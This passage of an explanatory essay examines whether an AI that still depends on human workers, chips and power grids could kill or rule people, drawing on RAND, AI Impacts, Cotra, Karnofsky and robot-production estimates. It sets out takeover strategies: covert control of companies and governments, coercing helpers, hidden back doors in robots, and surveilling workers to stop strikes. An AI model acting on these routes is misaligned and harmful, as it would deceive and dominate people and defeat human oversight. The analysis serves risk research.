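Housework tests are too short to answer Lee's question about durability. A pilot at a BMW factory offers slightly better evidence. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an older model of Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts there over ten months in 2025. It ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in ten months, and did one narrow job behind safety barriers.

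### Killing people or ruling them

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down for lack of power. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to recruit people and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last partly because it would have to keep hunting for survivors after society collapsed.

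An AI that needed people might stop working long before the last person died. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, easily enough for humanity to recover. But if AI still depended on tens of millions of workers, 800,000 survivors scattered around the world couldn't keep it running. Such an AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid mass killing as well as extinction.

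That reason might not stop an AI from attacking. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, and an AI could also overestimate its ability to run a power grid. The result would be as terrible for people as a successful attack, but it wouldn't be a takeover, because no AI would be left in control.

AI Impacts argues that a careful AI would practice making chips and running a power grid before it killed anyone, and that people could detect this much more easily than a lie about its goals. One reader objected that the argument overlooks ways an AI could partly get around these problems. An obvious one is to let companies automate chip factories and power stations for profit, which would allow the AI to practice openly at its owners' expense.

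An AI could also take control first and become self-sufficient later. In the debate over the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, one argument was that an AI in secure control could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people. If it killed everyone at all, it would then do so after the takeover.

Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical work. Karnofsky's definition of defeat also covers a world where people are alive but enslaved or contained. On Cold Takes, he suggests that AI without robots might recruit helpers and also threaten political leaders and company heads. It might make a deal with a government to defend some territory. It could also get people to build robots with hidden back doors, without telling them who would end up controlling the robots.

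### Whether workers could refuse

An AI that depends on people has taken over only if it can keep enough of them working. If power-station workers could end its rule by stopping work, for example, it wouldn't have taken over, because people could still take back control.

Workers' power over the AI depends on how soon their absence would disrupt it. If chip workers stopped work, the AI could keep running on its existing chips for a year or more, whereas a strike by grid workers could disrupt it within hours or days. But cutting off the electricity would also badly hurt people, because hospitals, water pumps and the workers' own homes depend on it. Grid workers might be able to cut off only the data centers, if the AI didn't control the switches.

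The people AI depends on would also have to know there was something to strike against. Most of them have never thought of themselves as working for AI. A technician at a gas plant, for example, works for a power company and gets paid monthly. If an AI gained control of the company's management, or of the government above it, her job might not change at all. The AI could keep tens of millions of people working without persuading them to support a takeover, as long as it gave them no reason to stop.

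Open rule would be harder to sustain. Lee agrees that AI might one day run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do all their work, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. But governments have often kept unwilling people at work with threats and rewards, and an AI that read everyone's messages might stop a strike before it spread. So isolated refusals would probably fail, though a sudden refusal by many essential workers might succeed. Experts could also do their jobs slowly or badly, and an AI that didn't understand their work would struggle to catch them.

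An AI that needs fewer people can take control more easily. Cotra thinks that once AI depends on only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. The number of people an AI needs also depends on how many copies of itself it wants to run. An AI that had already taken over might shut down most data centers and keep a few well-guarded ones, along with the workers who supplied them.

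The AI would only have to keep people working until it could replace them. That would probably take years, judging by *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The paper estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. If demand soared at the end of 2027, it considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Each robot needs many precise gear mechanisms called reducers, and the world now makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

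Even after that three-year expansion, replacing 20 million workers one for one would take almost seven years at 3 million robots a year, or two years at 10 million. Robots might work longer hours than people, or they might wear out quickly. Denain and Rivière also leave out the possibility that robots could help build more robots, which could speed up production considerably.

Workers could refuse to build their own replacements, but the AI might not need many workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, not counting workers at suppliers. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills. If a much smaller number of people kept working, tens of millions might lose their power over the AI.

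### Physical work and the word "most"

If "most economically valuable work" includes physical work, an AI that can do nearly all of it is close to self-sufficient. It could mine, build and repair as well as people do now. But "most" doesn't mean all, and the AI might be unable to maintain lithography machines, for example. It would then need the people who do that job, or enough time to learn from them. Even if it could control robots, it would also need millions of them in the right places.

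If "most work" means only computer work, the AI would need human helpers to take over and would have to acquire robots afterwards. It could shut down a power station remotely but would need people to repair it. It would rely more on persuasion and planning than an AI with its own robots would, so present-day AI's weakness at long-term planning would be a bigger obstacle.

An AI that still needed people would do best to gain control of companies and governments while their employees kept working as usual, as in Cotra's account of agents hidden inside an AI company. Open war would be a bad option because it could destroy power lines and kill the people who knew how to fix them.
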